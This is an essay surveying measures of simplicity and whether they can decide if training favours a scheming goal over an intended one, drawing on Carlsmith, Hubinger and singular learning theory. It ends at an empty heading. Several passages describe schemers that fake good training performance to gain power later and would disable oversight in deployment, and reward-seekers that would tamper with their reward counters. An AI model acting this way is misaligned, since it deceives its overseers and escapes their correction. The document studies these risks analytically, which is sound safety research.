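# What a measure of simplicity must satisfy before it can compare the motivations of neural networks

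## What is being claimed when one motivation is called simpler than another?

Some AI safety researchers try to predict what an AI system will want after training. A goal, or motivation, is whatever inside a system determines which outcomes it steers toward. Several of these predictions assume that one goal is simpler than another inside the system and that training favors what is simple, so training is more likely to produce the simpler goal. Checking such a claim requires a measure of simplicity, which is a rule that gives each goal (or each system with that goal) a number. Researchers have devised many such rules, mostly for other purposes, and two of them can rank the same pair of goals in opposite orders.

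### Networks, training and the goals that data leave open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A large network has a trillion or more. An input, such as a picture or a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. Successive layers multiply these numbers by weights, add up the results and pass the sums through a simple fixed function. The last layer gives the output, such as the next word or the next move in a game.

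A network's weights start out random, and training changes them by gradient descent. A computer scores the network's outputs on some examples, calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes all those changes at once, and repeats with new examples. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward that depends on how the system's actions turn out. Ordinarily nobody writes a goal into the weights. If the trained network tends to pursue some outcome, that tendency built up over many small adjustments.

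Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. Inductive bias is whatever in the network's design and training procedure makes some of these settings more likely to result than others. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely suspected inductive bias called simplicity bias, which is the tendency of training to favor, among functions that fit the data, those that are simpler in some appropriate sense. For example, a network trained on dots that lie roughly along a line is more likely to learn the line than an elaborate curve through the same dots.

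Training can leave a network's goal undetermined in the same way. In the standard illustration, an agent learns to play a video game in which a coin always sits at the end of the level. When the experimenters move the coin, the agent still runs skillfully to the end. Getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) recounts the case as an example of goal misgeneralization, a concept that Langosco and colleagues introduced to deep reinforcement learning in 2022.

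*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates "non-distinguishing" levels, where the intended goal and a rival goal earn the same reward, from "distinguishing" levels, where they earn different rewards. In one of its games, the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the rival goal is to reach the corner where the cheese usually lies. The experimenters never used the rival goal in training. Yet on distinguishing levels, the agents that did badly at reaching the cheese did well at reaching the corner, which suggests that they were competently pursuing another goal rather than failing for lack of skill.

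Better feedback does not always remove the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes a weather reporter that answers questions from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot check its answers about sunshine. An honest reporter can then earn the same reward throughout training as one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge true. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce the honest reporter, even if all the feedback is correct.

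The preferences that training leaves unspecified are at least partly orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of one shape and color in a maze, then put them in mazes with two objects. Although training had not required the agents to rank objects, the experimenters could give each object a single score per agent and correctly predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape mostly mattered more than color. But preferences from a first stage of training also survived a second stage with a different target, and where the two targets shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the result considerably. A measure of simplicity applied only to the finished goal would not account for this effect of training history.

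### The argument that needs a measure

The goals that cause most concern are those of schemers, models that perform well in training as a means to some other, longer-term goal. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2022) borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some want to please, and some want to control the company for their own ends, but all of them interview well. Hubinger argues that a schemer likewise behaves during training exactly like a model that is trying to do the right thing.

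*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) gives the fullest treatment of the argument and sorts the possible results of training into four classes. Training actively pressures the model to optimize consequences within a certain period, which the definitions call an "episode", and does not penalize the model for ignoring anything later.

- A training saint pursues the specified goal, meaning the thing that the reward process rewards.
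- A misgeneralized non-training-gamer pursues some other goal and does not aim at reward, though its goal happens to earn high reward in training.
- A reward-on-the-episode seeker values doing well by the reward process on the current episode for its own sake.
- A schemer aims at reward on the episode in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

An agent whose developers reward it for each coin it collects during an episode might come to want coins in this episode, coins forever, or the reward itself. The agent that wants coins in this episode is a training saint. The one that wants reward collects coins because they bring reward, and it might tamper with the coin counter instead if it could. The one that wants coins forever is a schemer only if it also understands that it is in training and judges that scoring well now will give it more power to get coins later. Without that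 understanding, it is a misgeneralized model, even though its goal is the same. Carlsmith also describes an agent that wants gold things in general. In a training environment where coins are the only gold things, this agent is indistinguishable from the saint, but it will go for gold cupcakes when they become easier to reach than coins.

These differences matter after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that a model seeking long-run power and a model seeking a good score on the current task can act identically in training, but in deployment the power-seeking model has reason to disable oversight.

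The simplicity argument for scheming starts from the premise that a very wide range of long-term goals would give a model a reason to perform well in training. The model might want coins forever, or any number of things unrelated to coins. The other classes allow a much narrower range of goals. So if training favors simple goals, it has more candidates to select from among schemers, and the simplest of these is likely to be simpler than the goal the developers specified. Let C(g) be the complexity of a goal g under some measure, S the set of goals that would motivate scheming, and g* the specified goal. The claim is then that the minimum of C(g) over S is lower than C(g*) and lower than the minimum for each remaining class.

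A large S makes a low minimum likely but does not guarantee it. It is easy to believe that something in S is simpler than g* if g* is to act in accordance with human values, but this is far less clear if g* is to get coins in this episode. Carlsmith notes that discussions of scheming often assume a complicated g*. Carlsmith also distinguishes this argument from a plain counting argument, in which schemers are likely because there are more ways to be one. The simplicity argument requires some particular schemer's goal to be simpler than the saint's. It is not enough for schemers as a group to be more probable beforehand, which Carlsmith calls "trivial simplicity."

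Carlsmith suspects that the simplest schemer's advantage in simplicity is tiny. A capable model of any class will already have concepts such as "coin" and "reward" in its picture of the world, so only the extra complexity of making one of those concepts its goal matters. Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion. A 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. If a typical non-schemer's goal needs a label of average length, and each bit takes one weight, then the simplest schemer saves at most 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-weight model. Carlsmith offers this as an aid to intuition and expects the details to be tricky. Still, if the margin is anywhere near that small, a measure that is arbitrary by even a few dozen bits cannot settle which goal is simpler.

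The argument also implies that if training selects very hard for simple goals, and its path does not matter, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that goal were "maximize hydrogen", an agent trained only on coins would end up wanting hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, and observes that the usual stories about schemers give them goals connected with their training. Assuming that whatever was prominent in training is simpler for the model to adopt would avoid this problem, but it would also favor non-scheming goals, because coins in this episode and reward were prominent in training too.

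### Length of code and number of weights

Carlsmith complains that discussions of the topic are "often problematically vague" about which notion of simplicity they use and in what sense training selects for it. He separates two notions. One, re-writing simplicity, concerns the length of the program one would get by working out what algorithm the network implements and writing it in a programming language such as Python. Carlsmith attributes this notion to Hubinger, who treats the total length as a sum in which only the goal's share differs between models. The notion presupposes that the network implements something more abstract than its own weights, since otherwise the program would just reproduce the network.

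Parameter simplicity depends on how many weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith admits that this is the hazier idea, because it is unclear how to count those weights, but prefers it for two reasons. It doesn't require choosing a programming language. It also concerns a resource that is limited during training, since an algorithm that uses fewer weights leaves more of them free for work that earns reward. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger sometimes seems to switch between the two notions without noting the difference.

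For the coin agent, "collect coins" is shorter as code than "collect coins until the episode ends", so wanting coins forever looks like the simpler goal. Whether it also takes fewer weights depends on what else the network contains. RobertKirk, in a comment on Hubinger's talk, objects that a model can have a long-term goal only if its picture of the world and its planning extend that far, so turning a short-term goal into a long-term one may not be a small change. A network that has only ever planned to the end of an episode might need a good deal of new machinery to plan beyond it.

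It is also unclear what is being measured. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a more recent restatement of this line of thought, notes that "simplicity" in these debates has usually meant the simplicity of the goal alone, not of all the weights involved in pursuing it. Its own simplicity consideration compares a single general motivation with a more complicated patchwork of narrow habits. Schemers and reward-seekers are both candidates for being simple, because in each case one general motivation can produce high-scoring behavior everywhere. This comparison therefore gives no reason to expect coins forever over reward. The post also treats motivations as a way of describing a system's behavior, without assuming any distinct mechanism inside it. If that is all a motivation is, there may be no separate set of weights to count.

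### What the argument requires of a measure

There is no agreed standard for a measure that compares goals. Zhang and colleagues propose that simplicity measures in general should apply across tasks and architectures, be computable for large trained networks, and be differentiable, so that training can optimize them. These criteria are meant for predicting and improving performance on new data, not for comparing motivations. Researchers disagree even about whether a measure must stay the same when the weights change but the function does not. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a complexity measure defined on weights depends on the choice of weights unless it is built to ignore such changes. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) regards insensitivity to one such change, the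 rescaling of layers, as desirable but not necessary.

The conditions below come from the simplicity argument itself. If any of them fails, the claim that one goal is simpler than another doesn't support the conclusion that training is more likely to produce it.

1. The ranking of two goals must not change with the description language, the programming language or code in which one measures their length; otherwise anyone can reverse the conclusion by choosing another language.
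2. The ranking must not change when someone writes the same network function with different weights; otherwise one and the same agent can come out as both the simpler and the more complex of a pair.
3. The measure must allow a goal's cost to be counted apart from the rest of the network; otherwise a saving on the goal may hide an equal or larger expense elsewhere, such as the reasoning by which a schemer works out that reward now means coins later.
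4. The measure must have a principled way to treat different goals that produce the same behavior; otherwise it may declare a tie between the very goals in dispute, or find a difference where there is only one goal under two descriptions.
5. The measure must track what training favors, so that a goal it ranks as simpler is, other things equal, a likelier product of training; otherwise even a correct ranking predicts nothing.

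Some of these conditions are hard to satisfy together. Zhang and colleagues compute their measure from a network's outputs along paths between pairs of data points, so rewriting the weights without changing the outputs cannot affect it. But the agent that wants coins in this episode, the one that wants coins forever and the one that wants reward can all have the same outputs on the training levels, and a measure computed only from those outputs would give them the same score. Distinguishing them requires either levels on which they act differently or a measure that depends on the weights, which could change when the weights are rewritten even if the outputs stay the same.

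## What measures of simplicity are available?

Measures of simplicity apply to different kinds of object. Kolmogorov complexity measures a string of symbols. Parameter count, weight norm and sharpness measure one setting of a network's weights. Prior mass measures a function, regardless of which weights compute it, while the learning coefficient and local volume measure the region of weight settings around a trained network. None of them takes a goal as input, so comparing two goals requires first representing each one as a string, a function or a network.

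A network with only two weights, a and b, can illustrate some of these measures. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. Its task is to return the input unchanged. If the squares of the inputs average 1, the mean squared error is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1.

### The shortest program

Judging an algorithm by the length of its code has a standard formal version. Choose a universal machine U, meaning a machine that can run any program written in some description language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x and stop:

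K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a million ones has a short program, because a loop can print it, but a record of a million coin tosses almost never does. Among strings of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The conditional complexity K_U(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine also receives y. Carlsmith's 50-bit label for a concept is informally a conditional complexity, with the model's existing concepts as y.

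No algorithm can compute K_U for every string. To find the shortest program, one would have to run all the shorter candidates and see what they print, but some of them run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Any program that prints x gives an upper limit on K_U(x), but usually one can't show that no shorter program exists. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) mentions two substitutes. One is the size of x after lossless compression, as in a zip file. The other estimates K_U(x) from how often random programs print x. By the coding theorem, a random program prints x with probability 2^(−K_U(x)), up to a constant factor, so a string that is printed often is simple.

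Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long the program runs. Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, adds a charge for time:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x }

Here t(p) is the number of steps that p takes. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the score, so a program that is ten bits longer but a million times faster scores better, because its speed lowers the score by about 20 bits. Kt is computable in principle. If a known program has a total score of s, any better program must be shorter than s bits and finish within 2^s steps, so the search is finite, though usually impossibly long. Another variant sets a time limit and takes the shortest program that finishes within it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies the same idea to probabilities, giving low probability to strings that take long to compute. A penalty for running time could count against schemers, because they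 do extra reasoning.

To apply any of this to a network, one has to choose a string to score. It could be the list of weights or the table of the network's outputs on some set of inputs, and these can have very different complexities. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) scores an input-output problem by the smallest value of number of states times number of symbols among the Turing machines (simple idealized computers) that solve it. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) scores trained networks, using lossy compression as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. During training, this score rose while the networks memorized their data and fell when they began to generalize. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have training objectives whose minimizers compress any dataset optimally, up to an additive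 constant, in the limit as the model's resources grow.

### Counting, weighing and shaking the weights

Parameter count is the number of weights in a network. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Zhou and Landsittel, 2026) gives the count for a network with p inputs, one hidden layer of H units and one output as D = (p + 2)H + 1. With three inputs and five hidden units, D is 26. But D is the same whatever values those 26 weights take, so it cannot distinguish two goals in networks of the same design. It is also a poor measure of what a network has learned. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) cites work on pruning (deleting weights) and distillation (training one network to imitate another) as evidence that the information in a trained network is partly independent of its number of weights.

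Carlsmith's parameter simplicity, which counts only the weights in use, has no agreed formula. The number of effective degrees of freedom is a distantly related statistical measure. Zhou and Landsittel estimate it by flipping some of the training labels, retraining the network and measuring how much its predictions shift toward the flipped labels. They then add up this responsiveness over all the data points. A network that ignores its labels scores 0, and one that can reproduce any labels scores 1 per data point. The result describes a training procedure on a dataset rather than a finished set of weights, and computing it requires retraining the network many times.

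The squared weight norm is the sum of the squares of all the weights, ‖w‖² = Σ wᵢ². Many training procedures add a multiple of it, α‖w‖², to the loss, so that training favors a large weight only if it reduces the rest of the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Zhou and Landsittel note that this penalty can be read as a Bayesian prior on the weights, with probability density proportional to exp(−α‖w‖²). Under this prior, a network with a larger norm is less probable before any data are observed. For the two-weight network at a = b = 1, the parameter count and the squared norm are both 2.

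Sharpness measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. The Hessian H is the table of all second derivatives of the loss, with entries ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. According to Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, the classical measure is its trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal:

Tr(H) = Σ ∂²L/∂wᵢ²

At a minimum of the loss, adding small random noise with standard deviation r to every weight raises the loss by about (r²/2)·Tr(H) on average. The two-weight network at a = b = 1 has a trace of 4, so noise with r = 0.1 adds about 0.02 to the loss. All of this curvature lies in one direction. If a increases slightly and b decreases by the same amount, the product ab and the loss hardly change. Petzka and colleagues propose a modified measure, relative flatness, which also accounts for the size of the weights and is computed for a single layer.

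The full Hessian of a billion-weight model has a billion billion entries, but researchers can estimate its trace without writing it out. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) measured a closely related curvature in Pythia-1B, an open language model whose developers released checkpoints, or copies saved throughout training. They measured the curvature of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence rather than the loss. The KL divergence measures how far the altered model's predicted probabilities are from the original's. They computed this curvature for each of the model's 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, on a task of closing nested brackets.

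### The share of random networks that compute a function

A network's random starting weights usually come from a bell curve or a uniform distribution. The prior mass of a function f is the probability that these weights already compute f, and its negative logarithm is a complexity in bits:

P(f) = Pr(a randomly initialized network computes f),  complexity = −log₂ P(f)

The coding theorem relates the same kind of quantity to Kolmogorov complexity, with random programs in place of random weights.

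Suppose a single unit receives an input x, either 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" when wx + v is positive and "no" otherwise. If w and v are drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, the unit outputs "yes" for both inputs with probability 3/8 and "no" for both with probability 3/8. Each of the two functions that distinguish the inputs has probability 1/8. If a function's complexity is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, each constant function has a complexity of about 1.4 bits and each of the other two has 3 bits. This bias toward constant functions comes from the way weights map to functions, without anyone having built it into the unit.

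With real-valued outputs, the probability of matching f exactly is usually zero, so the measure must either allow a tolerance or compare discrete answers on a finite list of inputs. For example, if both weights of the network abx are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the probability that ab falls within 0.1 of the target is about 2.7%, or 5.2 bits.

The obvious way to estimate P(f) is to draw many random networks and count how many compute f. This takes about 1/P(f) draws per success, so it is practical only for small networks and common functions, and anything a language model has learned is far too rare. P(f) still interests researchers because of a proposal that training behaves roughly like drawing networks at random and keeping those that fit the data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) cites evidence for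 this proposal from earlier work.

### How fast the good region shrinks

The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Take a network whose weights w* are at a minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε approaches zero,

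V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity, and λ is the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues introduced this local version, which belongs to one minimum instead of the whole space of weights. In the common case m = 1 the logarithm disappears, and V(ε) is simply proportional to ε^λ.

For the loss (ab − 1)², the minima form the curve ab = 1. The loss is below ε when ab lies between 1 − √ε and 1 + √ε. For a given value of a, this allows b to vary over an interval of width 2√ε/a. Adding up these widths for a between 1/2 and 2 gives an area of

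V(ε) = 2√ε · ln 4 ≈ 2.77 ε^(1/2)

so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. At ε = 0.01 the area is 0.277, and at ε = 0.0001 it is 0.0277, so a hundredfold stricter demand removes only nine tenths of the area. By contrast, a loss of (a − 1)² + (b − 1)² has a single minimum. Its good region is a disk of area πε, so λ = 1 and the same stricter demand removes 99% of the area. Both losses have two parameters, but (ab − 1)² fixes only one combination of them and leaves the other free.

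If the data determine all d weights of a network, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, then λ = d/2. Neural networks generally have lower values. A direction in which the loss doesn't change contributes nothing to λ, and one in which it rises only as the fourth power of the distance contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2. But λ need not correspond to a count of directions. Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, where λ = 1/4. They also translate λ into bits. Halving an already small error ε requires about λ more bits to specify the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats λ as a measure of a model's effective local complexity.

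*Programs as Singularities* (2025) shows how λ can differ from code length. It studies Turing machines whose code can contain errors, which makes each machine a point in a continuous space of parameters. If a machine corrects errors while it runs, a small chance of misreading its code has very little effect on its output. Many of the lowest-order terms in the expansion of the loss then vanish, which puts an upper bound on λ. Error correction takes extra code, so a longer program can have a lower λ than a shorter, more fragile one.

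Exact values of λ are known for only a few kinds of network. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive one for a two-layer network that squares the values in its hidden layer. With d inputs, p outputs and K hidden units, it has K(d + p) weights. At a typical solution, provided K is not too large,

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

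Each hidden unit loses one direction because its incoming and outgoing weights can trade off against each other, as a and b do. For 14 inputs, 7 outputs and 10 hidden units, λ is 100, slightly less than half the number of weights, which is 105. Under similar conditions, a solution that effectively uses only six of the hidden units has λ = 60. In this setting, λ is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use, which is what parameter simplicity was meant to measure.

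In Bayesian statistics, the learning coefficient λ also affects how probable a region of weight space is given the data. If two regions contain equally good solutions, the posterior probability of each after n data points is roughly proportional to n^(−λ). With a million data points, a region whose λ is lower by 1 is therefore about a million times more probable. Cullen and colleagues distinguish this from the question of when gradient descent moves from one region to the other, which λ doesn't predict.

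For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling. The estimator of Lau and colleagues is

λ̂ = nβ · [average loss of the samples − loss at w*]

A computer draws the samples near w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where L is the training loss. The first term favors low loss, and the second keeps the samples close to w*, with strength γ. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sampling favors low loss, and its recommended value, based on theory, is 1/log n. Each direction that the data constrain raises the average loss of the samples by about 1/(2nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives about 1/2 per direction. The computer generates the samples by taking gradient steps with added noise and a pull back toward w*. The estimates matched the known values in deep linear networks (networks like abx, but with large matrices in place of a and b) of up to 100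 million weights. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared sampling methods on such networks and found that methods with adaptive step sizes did best.

Language models have no known true value to check an estimate against. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighborhood of the trained model. They fixed this by confining the samples to settings that preserved the predictions, but the estimate then depended almost entirely on curvature. As they raised the inverse temperature, the estimate also kept growing with no natural stopping point, because weaker and weaker directions began to count as constrained.

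### A code that gives larger regions shorter names

Describing λ as a number of bits suggests a link with description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves such a link by extending the minimum description length principle, under which the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data.

1. A sender wants to transmit n data points to a receiver who has the same network architecture but not the trained weights. The sender first names a hypothesis, meaning a probability distribution p that the network can compute, and then sends the data in a code based on p. This two-part code spends log(1/p(x)) bits on each data point x. Its excess length, compared with a code based on the true distribution q, is R_n = (length of the name of p) + Σ log(q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ)).

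2. The network can compute infinitely many distributions, too many for names of finite length. The two parties therefore agree on a finite grid of hypotheses, such that every distribution the network can compute is within a KL divergence of ε from some member of the grid. In coding terms, KL divergence is the average number of extra bits per data point that one pays for using the wrong distribution.

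3. A hypothesis gets a short name if many weight settings come within ε of it. If those settings fill a share s of weight space, the name takes log₂(1/s) bits. A hypothesis that fills an eighth of the space has a 3-bit name, and one that fills 1/1,024 of it has a 10-bit name.

4. A finer grid fits the data better, but each region is smaller and each name longer. The best compromise is to make ε proportional to 1/n. The misfit then costs about 1/n bits per data point, which adds up to a bounded amount however large n becomes.

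5. The volume formula gives the size of the region around the true distribution. Substituting an ε proportional to 1/n makes the length of the name, and with it the whole excess, R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

If the data fixed every weight, the leading term would be (d/2) log n. In the two-weight example, with a million data points and (ab − 1)² as the KL divergence, the leading term is about 10 bits, compared with 20 if the data fixed both weights. So most of a network's weights can be redundant without lengthening the description. The architecture determines the length of each hypothesis's name through the share of weight space that the hypothesis fills, so no one has to choose a programming language.

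The proof assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly, that there are finitely many possible data points, that no probability gets arbitrarily close to zero, and that the data points are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe theoretical weakness for language, though treating each long chunk of text as one data point makes it more reasonable for pretraining. They say the framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The argument about schemers is largely about those later stages, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

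### Compressing the Pythia models

The theorem concerns an idealized code, but a rougher argument connects it with ordinary compression. Rounding the weights to a grid does little harm if the grid cell containing the trained network fits inside the region of low loss. A larger λ means a smaller region and so a finer grid. Comparing the two volumes gives, for d weights and an allowed loss increase of ε,

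bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. They rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. They also estimated λ for each checkpoint, which took about three and a half hours on a high-end processor for the largest model. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more values, so they were harder to compress. Over a large range of checkpoints, the relation was close to a straight line, with an R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) of at least 0.98 in each model. Compressing the weight matrices by factorization mostly gave the same ordering, though the results for the largest model leveled off late in training.

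This is good evidence that the estimates carry information about compressibility, but it is weaker than the R² suggests. The linear fits leave out some checkpoints. They also relate λ to the number of allowed values, whereas the formula predicts a linear relationship with the number of bits, which is the logarithm of that number. Both quantities also generally rose during training, and any two measures that do so would show some agreement.

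The absolute estimates of λ are not credible. They were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. For the largest model, the formula would allow less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, but even rounding each weight to one of two values takes a whole bit. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the values are unrealistic and change with the temperature setting, so they compare checkpoints of a single model under fixed settings. Comparing two models with different goals would raise the same difficulty unless the settings affected both estimates equally.

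Different measures of complexity can also move in opposite directions during training. In Pythia-1B, the curvature that Ji and colleagues measured fell by a median factor of 9.4 before rising again late in training, while the λ estimates of Urdshals and colleagues for the same model rose smoothly. These results don't contradict each other, because the two teams used different text and Ji and colleagues varied one component at a time. But the model's parts became simpler for much of training if complexity is measured by curvature, while the model became more complex if it is measured by λ.

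### The volume around one trained network

The learning coefficient describes only the rate at which a region shrinks. Local volume measures the region itself, at a tolerance that the researcher chooses. Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network with weights θ, the anchor, and a cost C that says how much worse or how different another network is. The neighborhood S is the largest set of weight settings that one can reach from θ in a straight line without the cost ever reaching ε. If μ is the probability distribution that generates a network's initial weights, then

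local volume = μ(S),  complexity = −log μ(S)

μ can also be ordinary volume, but then some neighborhoods have infinite volume. For example, a weight attached to a pixel that is always blank can take any value without affecting the output.

The measure has two versions, which differ in the cost function C. In the loss version, C is the average loss on a dataset, so a neighbor may behave differently from the anchor as long as its loss is low. In the KL version, C is the average KL divergence from the anchor's outputs, so a neighbor must behave almost exactly as the anchor does. The KL version needs inputs but no correct answers, and C is zero at the anchor even if training stopped before reaching a minimum. Scherlis and Belrose mainly use the KL version.

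Local volume is smaller than prior mass because it includes only one neighborhood. The network abx computes the same function at a = b = −1 as at a = b = 1, but the straight line between them passes through a = b = 0, where the output is always zero. The neighborhood of one therefore excludes the other. Even where a and b are both positive, a straight line from a = b = 1 cannot follow the curve ab = 1 very far, so the neighborhood also excludes distant points on that curve.

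To estimate the volume, the computer picks a random direction from the anchor and searches for the distance r at which the cost reaches ε. In N dimensions, ordinary volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the neighborhood extends 1% further contributes more than 10^130,000 times as much to that average. A few extremely rare directions dominate the average, and a random sample almost certainly misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the imbalance, using gradient statistics that common training software already stores. Their estimates may still be far too low but are very unlikely to be much too high, so they trust the larger of two estimates for the same network.

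Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance of randomly drawing a network within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the 31-million-weight Pythia model at about one in 10^(360 million), or 1.2 billion bits. As they tightened the tolerance, the volume shrank about as fast as it would if the data fixed every weight. That rate corresponds to a λ of around 15 million, whereas Urdshals and colleagues' estimates are in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the cause is their use of KL divergence or of the initialization distribution.

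### What researchers can compute for language models

Parameter count and weight norm can be computed exactly for any model whose weights are available. The other figures for language models are estimates, and they describe whole networks or their components.

| Measure | What it scores | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | A string | Uncomputable; compression gives upper limits |
| Variants that charge for time | A string | Kt is computable in principle, but out of reach in practice |
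| Parameter count, weight norm | A setting of the weights | Exact for any model with available weights |
| Sharpness | A setting of the weights, on a dataset | Ji and colleagues measured a related curvature in the components of Pythia-1B |
| Prior mass | A function, on stated inputs | Counting random draws works only for small networks and common functions |
| Learning coefficient | The region around a minimum, on a dataset | Urdshals and colleagues estimated it for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights |
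| Local volume | The region around a trained network, on a dataset | Scherlis and Belrose estimated it for Pythia 31M |

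## Does the ranking depend on the language in which goals are described?

The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) of a string x depends on U, the machine that runs the programs. Carlsmith notes that discussions of the subject often ignore this because changing the machine changes the complexity by at most a constant. That is true, but it does not by itself determine which of two particular goals is simpler.

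### The invariance theorem

Suppose U and V are universal machines, each with its own description language. Because U is universal, some string makes U behave exactly like V when placed before a program written for V. This string is a translator, and K_U(V) is the length of the shortest one. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives a short proof that the translator limits how much description lengths can differ between the two machines.

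1. Let p be the shortest program that makes V output x. Its length is K_V(x).
2. Give U the translator followed by p. U now behaves like V, so it outputs x.
3. U therefore has a program for x of length K_U(V) + K_V(x), and its shortest program for x cannot be longer than that:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V)

Swapping the machines in the same argument gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + K_V(U). So for every x, the two complexities differ by at most the length of the longer translator. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at this invariance theorem independently in the 1960s.

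The theorem is reassuring for long strings. If both translators take 100 bits, two machines agree to within 0.01% about a string with a complexity of a million bits. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that estimates from different "reasonable" languages would agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". He concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is, for practical purposes, a unique number. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a long novel, but they matter a great deal for goals if Carlsmith is right that the simplest schemer saves at most 50 bits.

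### Why a 12-bit gap guarantees nothing

Suppose goal g is Δ bits simpler than goal h on machine U. On V, g may cost up to K_V(U) bits more than it did on U, and h may cost up to K_U(V) bits less. Hence

K_V(h) − K_V(g) ≥ Δ − K_U(V) − K_V(U)

The theorem guarantees that g stays simpler only if Δ is greater than the combined length of the two translators. Suppose wanting coins forever is 12 bits simpler than wanting coins in this episode, and each translator takes 100 bits. On the other machine, wanting coins forever could be anywhere from 212 bits simpler to 188 bits more complex. Yet if every extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, a 12-bit difference makes wanting coins forever 4,096 times as probable as wanting coins in this episode.

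It is easy to build a language that reverses a given comparison. Suppose g is simpler than h on U. Let V output h when its program is the single digit 0, and run the rest of the program on U when the first digit is 1. V is still universal, but h is now simpler than g, because the shortest program for h is one bit long and the shortest program for g is one bit longer than it was on U. This works for any two goals, however large the original gap.

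Müller uses the same construction with a string of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary machine but has a one-bit program on the rigged one. The rigging is easy to detect in that case, because an ordinary machine needs a translator of about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. It is much harder to detect with goals, because the translator has to contain only a description of h and a short routine for reading the first digit. If h takes 60 bits to describe, the translator's length may be well within the hundreds of bits that Kolmogorov was prepared to tolerate between reasonable languages.

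Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ran into this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* when they asked whether simplicity could reveal what a person wants. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. They point out that one could choose a language in which a favored pair is the string "0" and every other pair is extremely long. They therefore state their results for "reasonable" languages, and say that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

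### Would more data remove the disagreement?

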